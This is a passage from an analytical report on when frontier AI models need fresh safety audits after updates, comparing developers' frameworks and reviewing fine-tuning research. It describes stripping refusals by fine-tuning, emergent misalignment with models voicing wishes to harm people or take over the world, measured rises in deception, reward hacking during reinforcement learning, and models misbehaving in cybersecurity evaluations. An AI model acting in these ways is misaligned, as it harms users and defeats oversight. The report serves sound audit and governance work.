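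In the second version of its framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind removed the numbers and planned instead to regularly evaluate its most powerful models and any that showed an exceptional increase in capability. Under the third version, from September 2025, it assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and reassesses later versions of the model that have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

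Gemini 4 Argon's large jump would presumably count as a material increase. Neon's small lead over Carbon might not, if Google DeepMind treated Neon as a later version rather than a new model. The label a company chooses for a release can therefore affect how much testing the release needs.

### Microsoft's two-stage screen

Microsoft's February 2025 framework divides assessment into a light stage and a deep one. In the first stage, Microsoft looks for leading indicators, which are general abilities likely to accompany dangerous ones. It runs benchmarks for reasoning, science and mathematics, long documents, spatial understanding, software engineering, and the ability to plan and use tools.

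Microsoft screens models for frontier capabilities during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment. It repeats the screen at least every six months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. If a model shows frontier capabilities, it gets a deeper assessment of whether it can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or operate autonomously in dangerous ways. Testers rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical.

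Microsoft checks whether a model is at the frontier, so unlike developers whose rules are based on improvement, it does not need an accurate estimate of how much better the model is than its predecessor. A developer with no earlier audit to compare against could use the same rule for its first powerful model.

Like a general index, though, the screen's indicators could miss a gain confined to hacking. Adding a few inexpensive cyber and biology tests to the first stage would reduce that risk considerably. The screen also should not become more lenient merely because other models have improved, since a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be ordinary but no less dangerous.

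### Why judgement replaced the numbers

Anthropic has given several reasons for moving away from fixed rules, and some of them bear on testing more than others.

The practical reason is the strongest. A three-month deadline made the tests worse, and nobody could calculate a buffer or convert post-training gains into effective compute. A precise trigger that depends on a poor measurement gives outsiders less protection than it appears to. Anthropic adds in Version 3.4 that AI is changing too quickly to specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It now prefers to require a strong argument for safety, using the best evidence available at the time.

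Another reason is competition. Anthropic previously committed to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now argues that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. However, a footnote in Version 2.2 of the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without them.

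This argument is about pausing and expensive safeguards. It does much less to justify dropping the fourfold trigger for testing. A comprehensive assessment that Anthropic hoped to finish in about a month, and that could run partly alongside training, is far less of a burden than an indefinite pause. Anthropic could have relaxed its commitments on safeguards and kept a fixed point for starting a deeper assessment.

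Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked, fix what had not, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gave it a qualified welcome. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice. It describes Risk Reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still largely depend on what the company reports about itself. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures.

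Anthropic also acknowledges that flexible standards create a problem, because one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers have to provide these assessments and whether the assessments are adequate.

### How the judgements have turned out

Anthropic was already relying on a judgement about relative capability before Version 3.0. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It did this because ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automating a junior AI researcher's work had become difficult and required more subjective assessments than it wanted. Claude Opus 4.6 met the condition, and Anthropic published the report in February 2026 even though it had concluded the model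 was below the threshold.

Some comparisons since then have been easy. Anthropic (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. In July, by contrast, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed (*System Card*, 2026). Any reasonable rule would probably have treated these two releases differently.

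An assessment can also become outdated for reasons unrelated to capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because uncertainty had grown after incidents in which models behaved badly during cybersecurity evaluations. A trigger based on effective compute would not have detected those incidents, so a re-audit rule needs a condition for new evidence as well as one for capability gains.

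The hardest case has been Anthropic's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which the company admits has been difficult to put into practice. Under version 2.2, the threshold was met if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it normally did in two, or about 1,000 times at the 2018–2024 rate of 35 times a year. Version 3.1 clarified that a doubling meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. Version 3.4 requires progress to be double both the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without major help from AI and the rate it would otherwise expect. The threshold is not met if AI research tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

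The verdicts in autumn 2026 were correspondingly close together and hard to reconcile:

- **1 September:** Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up its research was in line with current trends, and that METR's external testing was consistent with this.
- **5 November:** METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.
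- **9 November:** The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 concluded that this model did not meet the threshold but called the assessment uncertain.
- **10 November:** Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold after all, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that this is compatible with the system card, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

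Anthropic deserves some credit for acting on a forecast instead of waiting for a finished model to confirm it. But none of the verdicts on individual models found that the model had crossed the threshold. Each model could be a small step from the last while the company as a whole crossed a threshold, which is a good reason to assess a developer's rate of progress as well as its releases.

Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows these documents closely, argues more broadly in his review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data, finds that the new model scores moderately higher than the old one, and then decides whether that is enough to cross a threshold. He calls this "a function of vibes" but believes that it usually produces good decisions. He agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 was below the company's higher biology threshold but disagrees about automated research,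 citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3.

Mowshowitz asked what biology score would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion. The request is modest and fair, because Anthropic could write down before the tests a result that would change its mind and still be free to weigh all the evidence. Without such a result, Anthropic could too easily decide each time that a new score, though higher than the last, is not high enough to change its conclusion.

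### The case for keeping a fixed minimum

In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. One criterion was that a company should set how often it runs evaluations in terms of both time and effective compute. Overall scores were low, from 8% to 35%.

A time limit catches gains from post-training, while a compute limit catches a large pre-training run that finishes well before the next scheduled test. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's rule had both limits. Version 3.4 has a time limit for publishing Risk Reports but no compute limit, so it is weaker by this criterion.

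A company could satisfy SaferAI's criterion by running poor tests at regular intervals, as Anthropic's three-month deadline had begun to encourage, or by testing only after a 100-fold increase or every five years. Test frequency is useful to outsiders mainly because it is easy to check, and a framework that scores well on it could still be weak in more important ways.

Even so, the case for a fixed minimum is good. The experience with the AI research threshold shows that a number may not settle whether a model is dangerous. But a number used only to decide when to start an assessment can be much cruder, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed gain. A rough estimate of effective compute is enough to show that a model with 10 times as much as the last audited one should have a full audit.

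The best arrangement would probably combine the two approaches. A developer would commit to a full audit after a set rise in measured capability or a set time, whichever came first, and could use its judgement to audit earlier but not later. The time limit would have to be long enough for good work, and the developer could publicly revise these thresholds when they became outdated. Version 2.2 came close to this. Its main fault was measuring post-training in months, when better measures of capability now exist.

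### Applying the rules to Model M

Model M had its full audit in January. The table below shows how the rules apply to three of the invented changes and includes Version 2.2 for comparison. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft use their 2025 frameworks.

| Rule | A: pre-training run with 6 times the effective compute | B: reinforcement learning that raises cyber success from 20% to 60% | D: new tools and customer fine-tuning |
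|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Version 2.2 | Comprehensive assessment | Possibly none until six months have passed, unless the officer orders one | Counts towards the six months |
| Anthropic, Version 3.4 | Separate analysis if judged "significantly more capable" | Depends on whether one field is enough to count | Probably waits for the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI | Covered as a new frontier model | Covered if it could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Covered if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply |
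| Google DeepMind | Assessment before release | New assessment if the increase is material | New assessment if the tools add meaningful new capabilities |
| Microsoft | Screen, then a deeper assessment if at the frontier | Deeper assessment if the general benchmarks reveal the gain | Screen within six months |

Change A is the easy case. It exceeds Anthropic's old fourfold trigger and exactly reaches Google DeepMind's old sixfold one. If effective compute rose steadily, it would also have passed OpenAI's original twofold trigger a third of the way through the run. Under the newer rules, a developer would struggle to argue that such a model was a minor update.

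The rules differ more clearly on Change B. Under Version 2.2, reinforcement learning would have counted only when the six months ran out, so if Model M's developer made the change in February, the model could have gone until July without a comprehensive assessment. Version 3.4 could require an assessment at once, but only if Anthropic decided that a tripled success rate in one field makes the whole model significantly more capable. That policy also has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic tests for them and reports the results in its system cards. OpenAI's rule fits this change better because it has a separate threshold for cyberattacks, and a tripled score is a strong reason to think the model might reach it.

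OpenAI's list is most useful for Change D, because it includes the opening of fine-tuning as a possible reason for a new assessment. Under Anthropic's rule, the release of a more capable model triggers the separate analysis, but Change D leaves the weights unchanged. Anthropic would have to report any noteworthy change to its safeguards in the next Risk Report, but by then customers could have been training their own versions of Model M for months.

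## How fine-tuning and other later changes alter an audited model

Fine-tuning and other later changes can alter what an audited model can do, what it tends to do when it has a choice, and how well its safeguards hold. Auditors have to test all three, because one can change while the others stay the same. *Bioalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning a Llama model and a Qwen model to favour biological systems more. The models' scores on five standard ability tests moved by at most 2.4 percentage points, so an auditor who repeated only those tests would have seen almost no change.

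Auditors can also easily mistake a loss of refusals for a gain in knowledge. A model that knows dangerous biology but refuses every question about it scores zero, as does a model that knows no biology. If fine-tuning removes the first model's refusals, its score jumps even though it has learned nothing new.

### What fine-tuning adds to ability

Reinforcement learning has become a major source of reasoning ability, and better reasoning can make misuse more practical if users can still get around a model's refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Later fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals further. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models'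 weights.

Fine-tuning on examples from a single field usually has a narrower effect. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports experiments on two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Accuracy on biology questions similar to the training data kept rising after accuracy on less familiar biology had peaked. A company that tests its fine-tuned model only on questions like its training data will therefore tend to overestimate the model's general ability in the field. Even a narrow gain can matter to an auditor, though, because an attacker may need only one narrow skill.

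Before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much a determined attacker could gain by fine-tuning the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They took the role of this attacker, using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning tools, and trained one version of the model that almost never refused, one for biology that could browse the web, and one for hacking that could use a computer terminal.

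The biology scores rose substantially. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%. But on finding errors in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned version stayed below the expert baseline of 54%, even after training aimed at that skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and to the browsing tool, so the largest gain came mostly from the loss of a safeguard.

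The model's hacking ability barely changed. After training on 264 security challenges, it did slightly better on a separate professional-level set, but the difference was within the margin of error. Three other ways of drawing out more ability each added at most four percentage points. In simulated networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time.

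On most tests, the fine-tuned versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was generally a little better at biology than other open-weight models, but Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned those models, so the comparison probably overstates how much danger gpt-oss added.

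Outsiders checked the method but could not fully check the conclusion. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine, including five of the six that METR considered most urgent. It did not adopt the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds for biology internally in advance, but it did not disclose them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though METR's conclusions did not change. The review also did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology company that might retrain the model extensively and publish the result.

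The small gain in hacking may not hold for newer models. Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw were general, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too early, and specialised training could not easily fix them. A model that already handles long tasks well might gain much more from the same training, so each new generation needs its own worst-case test.

Thinking Machines, another developer of open-weight models, ran a narrower version of the test in 2026 on its Inkling and Inkling-Small models. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company fine-tuned the models to comply with harmful requests and found no new uplift on tasks involving cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that removing refusals does not necessarily make a model more dangerous than those already available.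 But Thinking Machines published no scores and described no training to increase dangerous skills, so the result is weak evidence about what dangerous skills a well-funded attacker could add.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The effect therefore seems to have depended on the apparent purpose of the examples as well as the flaws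 in the code.

The original rates of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. The rate was about 20% on eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions that they chose in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, the largest with 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each open-weight model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared the two to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. They ran each comparison twice with different random starting conditions. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only 2 of the 12 open-weight models did so in both runs, each with more than 200 billion weights. Three more did so in one run.

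Stopping training early can sometimes prevent the effect, because most models learned to write insecure code before their wider behaviour changed. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping earlier would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and stopping early could not have prevented this in any of them without losing more than 10% of the skill. Since the tests included questions about harm and safety, some of the measured misalignment was probably the trained behaviour itself.

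In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) widened the comparison to 104 combinations of 8 open-weight models and 13 training datasets. They used 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out items on the same subject as the training. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers, and these showed almost no change.

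They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

If a model deceived in 50% of cases before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards, the shift would be 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. The number in each model's name below is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in ability (percentage points) |
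|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

An average across behaviours can hide a change in one of them. Gemma-4-31B looks almost unaffected on average, but its shift in deception is larger than that of Qwen3-32B, whose average shift is more than twice as large. The commonly used eight-question test can also miss changes in specific behaviours. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on that test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Training on insecure code produced a score of zero on the test but an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

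Schreiber and Goldstein found a strong relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility, whereas a newer study by Domingues and colleagues found no clear one. The results are less contradictory than they look, because the earlier correlation depended mainly on models above 200 billion weights, and the largest model in the newer study has 70 billion. The newer study also averaged over many datasets, some much closer to openly harmful behaviour than insecure code is. An auditor still shouldn't assume that a small model is safe from the effect, since the most affected model in the table has only 14 billion weights.

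Some of these figures are uncertain for other reasons. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once. Ministral-3-14B also became less capable, so some of its worse answers may have been mistakes. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect its unusual architecture, because the fine-tuning method left much of the network untouched. A different method might have affected it more.

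*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces emergent misalignment to a pattern of internal activity that exists before the fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern throughout training reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size left it at 27.5%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards on particular questions. If this works for frontier models, auditors might eventually be able to tell in advance which questions to ask again.

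Repairs may only partly undo the damage from fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues report in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty reduced the rate to 20–25%, depending on the method. They also cite evidence that some remedies hide the problem, leaving a model that passes standard tests but misbehaves in particular contexts. A re-audit should therefore include prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data as well as general ones.

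For Model M, these findings are at least as relevant to Change B as to Change C. Ordinary legal documents resemble the harmless controls more than the data that caused misalignment. Reinforcement learning can cause misalignment without any harmful examples if the model learns to earn rewards by exploiting flaws in the task instead of doing the work. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which this happened. The developer of Change B would need to check for such misalignment even if its only aim was to improve performance on cyber tasks.

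### Safeguards that weaken by accident

Change C is more likely to affect the model's refusals. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets unintentionally eroded a model's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in models of the standard design. They also saw some decline in alignment in their own experiments, even after training on secure code.

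Even a small increase in the failure rate can matter, because an attacker can keep trying. If Model M's safeguards fail in 1% of independent attempts before the legal fine-tuning and 5% afterwards, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds rises from 18% to 64%. An auditor who tried each harmful request only once might not notice the difference.

Deliberate attempts to remove refusals are much more effective. Wallace and colleagues brought refusals close to zero while preserving the model's general ability, and Thinking Machines concludes that refusal is not a durable safeguard for an open-weight model. Only one skilled team needs to succeed, because it can publish the altered model for people who could not have made it themselves. The original developer cannot force anyone to install a corrected version.

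Even if the developer keeps the weights private, customers who can fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, as in Change D, may override its safeguards. But the developer can at least monitor what they do and withdraw their access. An audit of Change D would need to test that monitoring, because safety no longer depends only on the safeguards inside Model M.

Some developers try to make dangerous knowledge harder to recover by leaving it out of the pre-training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, because models trained on filtered data resist harmful fine-tuning much better than models patched afterwards. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how researchers bypassed a biology model's data filtering by fine-tuning the model on the kind of data the filter was meant to exclude. A tool that searches outside documents can also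 supply the missing knowledge.

Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but no such reduction, and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest. An auditor who accepts filtering as a reason for a lighter audit should ask for evidence that it lowered the relevant scores.

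### Tools, test set-ups and thinking time

A model can also improve without any change to its weights. ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). If an auditor had used the standard set-up and the developer later released the model with the adapted one, the audit would have missed a gain of almost 30 percentage points.

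The same tool can help a model much more in one field than in another. Browsing helped gpt-oss with biology, but when Wallace and colleagues gave it a browser for hacking challenges, it did not try to use the browser 74% of the time. For Change D, the auditor would need to test the new tools separately on each kind of dangerous task. Repeating any task that Model M had failed for lack of a tool would also be sensible, since those results are the most likely to be out of date.

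Extra computation when a model is used, often called inference compute, can partly replace training. A model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and choose among them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per request can match the effect of about 100 times as much training compute. General abilities usually level off after that, but gains continue for longer in mathematics and programming, where answers are often easy to check. The estimates come mostly from older models and are a poor basis for predicting how a particular new model will perform.

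The gpt-oss experiments show that the benefit of repeated attempts depends on how they are used. In biology, Wallace and colleagues had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve its scores. Repetition could help more with hacking, because a computer can recognise a successful attack. They estimated that 367 attempts would give the model a 75% chance of solving a professional-level hacking challenge at least once. An attacker looking for flaws could make that many attempts on a copy of the software, but would risk discovery on a live system. An auditor therefore needs to know the limits on both use and the model's thinking time. If the developer later relaxes either limit, the model is no longer being used under the conditions that were audited.

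### Distillation and compression

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less training compute, and they estimate that distillation can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of about ten. A developer could therefore release a student that seems modest when judged by its own training compute but has much of its teacher's ability.

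The student can also acquire its teacher's tendencies. Schreiber and Goldstein, and Domingues and colleagues, cite research in which behavioural traits, including misalignment, passed from teacher to student through training data that contained no obvious sign of them. The results of a full audit of the teacher are a useful guide to what to look for in the student, but they cannot show that the student's safeguards work, because the student may have learned the teacher's skills without its refusals.

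Compression makes a model cheaper to run, for example by storing each weight less precisely (quantization) or removing some weights (pruning). Tse and colleagues include both methods among the changes that a worst-case test of an open-weight model's safeguards should cover, and report that current safeguards typically fail against at least one change in the full range. A compressed version of Model M would probably need only a light check of its abilities, but its refusals would need a fresh test.

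### Whether to count compute after pre-training

Regulators who use training compute as a trigger have to decide whether these later changes count towards it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only the large pre-training run. They give three reasons:

- The established scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so there is no empirical basis for setting a threshold on the combined total.
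- Fine-tuning usually uses around 1% as much compute as pre-training. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was about 14%, so including it would hardly change the total.
- Developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times. Measuring, reporting and evaluating every version would be extremely burdensome and would bring many more companies under regulation.

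Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter, and they do not claim that post-training is unimportant. They want a model's safeguards to depend on capability evaluations. Those evaluations should include fine-tuning to draw out the model's full ability, and developers should repeat them periodically and for each new model family.

Pistillo and Villalobos reply that a count limited to pre-training would leave loopholes, because a developer could keep the initial run below the threshold and obtain the remaining ability in other ways.

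| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning | A detectable general improvement from about 14.4% more compute | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one run or several |
| Model reuse, including distillation | Up to about 10 times less compute for similar ability | Lower the threshold tenfold, or cover any model whose teacher is above it |
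| Model expansion, which adds new weights to a trained model | 20–76% less compute | Lower the threshold to about a half or a fifth |
| More inference compute | 100 to 1,000 times as much per request replaces about 100 times as much training compute | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

The 15% figure comes from a scaling law for pre-training. Because a model's loss varies randomly by about 1%, Pistillo and Villalobos look for a 2% improvement, which is unlikely to be chance. In the scaling law they use, loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.15. Reducing loss by 2% therefore takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

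A regulator can use this calculation to determine when more general training should produce a measurable general improvement. It does not work for specialised training, which can greatly improve one skill while barely affecting average loss. Change B used only 5% as much compute as Model M's training, so it would not count under the 15% rule despite its large effect on cyber tasks. It would fall even further below the European Union's threshold of one third for companies that modify someone else's model.

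Counting only pre-training compute has also become harder to defend since 2024. Heim and Koessler could reasonably treat fine-tuning as a small addition then, but developers have since greatly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. Repeating Change B with ten times the compute would take half as much compute as Model M's original training. Researchers have begun to fit scaling curves to reinforcement learning, but regulators cannot yet use these curves to combine it with pre-training in a single measure of ability.

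The practical argument is still strong for customers and other outside companies. Pistillo and Villalobos accept much of it, noting that by the end of 2024 Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama models alone. Testing them would cost far more than counting their compute. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls evaluating thousands of models an unsolved problem, made worse by the cost of fine-tuning each one to see what an attacker could do with it.

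The same argument is much weaker for a frontier developer's own training. The developer already knows how much compute each run uses, so it could easily report a running total. Regulators could require this without asking for a full audit after every run. That would close the simplest loophole, in which a developer moves a large part of its training from one stage to the next.

Inference compute is harder to include in a running total. The same model may spend a second answering one customer and a day working on another's problem, so under the proposed rule it could be below the threshold for the first customer and above it for the second. It would be simpler for the auditor to test the model at the highest inference setting the developer allows, and for the developer to arrange a new test before raising that limit.

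No compute threshold is likely to catch changes in tendencies or safeguards. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on only 5,400 examples of insecure code. At an assumed 500 tokens per example, that would be 2.7 million tokens. For a model pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, the fine-tuning would use roughly 0.00003% of the original compute. A threshold low enough to include it would also include almost every harmless adaptation.

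Tse and colleagues propose that developers of open-weight models should retest the affected parts after any material change to the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools, agentic abilities, or form of release. This rule would cover all the changes to Model M if its own developer made them, including the new tools in Change D, which require no training. It would not apply to the company behind Change C unless it also covered outside modifiers. Someone would also have to decide which changes are material, which is difficult when a few thousand examples can be enough to alter how a model behaves.

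## When an earlier audit can still be relied on

Most updates to an audited model are too small to justify another full audit. The developer can instead argue that the earlier findings still apply, because the new version is no more capable than the audited one, has the same safeguards, and will reach the same users with the same tools and limits. The developer has to test each of these premises separately, and also check that the new version is not more inclined to cause harm.

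### Testing each premise

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power set out such arguments in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Their safety cases mostly stay valid until the next design change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that AI is less settled, because developers discover a model's abilities after training it and keep changing it. They propose a pattern for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer has to show that:

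- it followed a formal procedure for making the change;
- the new version is not worse than the previous one, or another comparison system, on safety benchmarks by a statistically significant amount;
- safety indicators from real use stay within limits that it set in advance;
- there is a record of who rechecked and approved the updated safety case.

The benchmark condition is too lenient, because a short test rarely produces a statistically significant result. If the old version succeeded at 20 of 100 hacking tasks and the new one at 30, the difference would not be significant at the usual 5% level, and the update would pass. Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues use a better standard called non-inferiority. The developer chooses the largest acceptable difference in advance and must then show, with a stated confidence, that the true difference is smaller. To rule out a rise of 5 percentage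 points from 20% with 95% confidence, each version would have to attempt about 350 tasks, even if their scores were identical.

Testers should run both versions with the best elicitation methods now available. Comparing the new version's results with scores from the original audit would mix up improvements in the model with improvements in testing.

To show that the conditions are the same, the developer can compare the current tools, users, usage limits and fine-tuning access with those in the audit report. But conditions outside the developer's control can change too. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that other steps in an attack may become easier for reasons unrelated to AI. If a laboratory service starts selling something that attackers previously had to make themselves, an unchanged model may become more dangerous.

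Some safeguards carry over to a new version of a model better than others. A content filter that runs separately from the model may work just as well with the new version, though testers should confirm this with a sample of attacks. Refusals depend on the model's weights, and further training can accidentally weaken them, so they need retesting after any such training. Both safeguards also need testing against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) discovered since the audit.

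### Finding which evidence to replace

An update may leave much of an audit valid. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that one study's result can support the next step in an argument only if the two match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if separate evidence covers the difference. A shared label can hide a mismatch. For example, a developer may test "the model" on its own, while a customer uses "the model" inside a product with a search tool. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because of how the tools were built, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

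Auditors could compare each old finding with the updated model in the same way. Change D gives Model M new tools but leaves its weights alone, so the January results on questions answered without tools still apply, but the results on hacking tasks do not. Change C alters the weights, so every finding about the model's behaviour needs at least a brief comparison. Findings about the original developer's security would be unaffected, but they don't cover the security of the company that did the fine-tuning.

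Software engineers have more systematic methods for this. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a procedure that identifies which parts of a safety argument an updated system can reuse. The procedure then works back from the evidence to the main claim and marks for revision any goal that has lost its support. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) adds an estimate of the cost of replacing each piece of evidence, so engineers can plan the work by cost and importance to safety.

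These methods depend on knowing which parts of a system a change affects. Nobody can yet trace this reliably in a neural network. For example, training a model on insecure code can change its answers to unrelated questions. Auditors can still rank evidence by cost and importance, as these methods do, but they also need some broad tests of behaviour that the update was not expected to affect.

They also need to know what the original conclusion assumed. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) proposed recording every assumption in a risk model, along with the evidence for it and how confident people are in it. Similarly, when OpenAI accepts a model's risks under its Frontier Governance Framework, it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. Publishing those conditions would let outsiders notice when one occurs.

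### OpenAI's exemption and Anthropic's groupings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows a finding about one model's capability to carry over to models derived from it. If OpenAI has determined that a model does not cross a High threshold, models that it distills, fine-tunes or quantizes from that model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

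This rule is sensible when the original audit showed that the model could not provide serious help with an attack even without refusals, because a fine-tuned version that refuses less often would still lack the ability. The rule is riskier for a model just below the threshold, and it doesn't limit how many times OpenAI can adapt a model and still rely on the original finding.

The exemption doesn't apply to OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI has rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so models derived from it don't qualify. Their safety depends partly on safeguards, which OpenAI would have to check again in each version. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards between deployments, which could save a lot of work even if it rechecks that they function. The exemption may not last, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting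 the framework in August.

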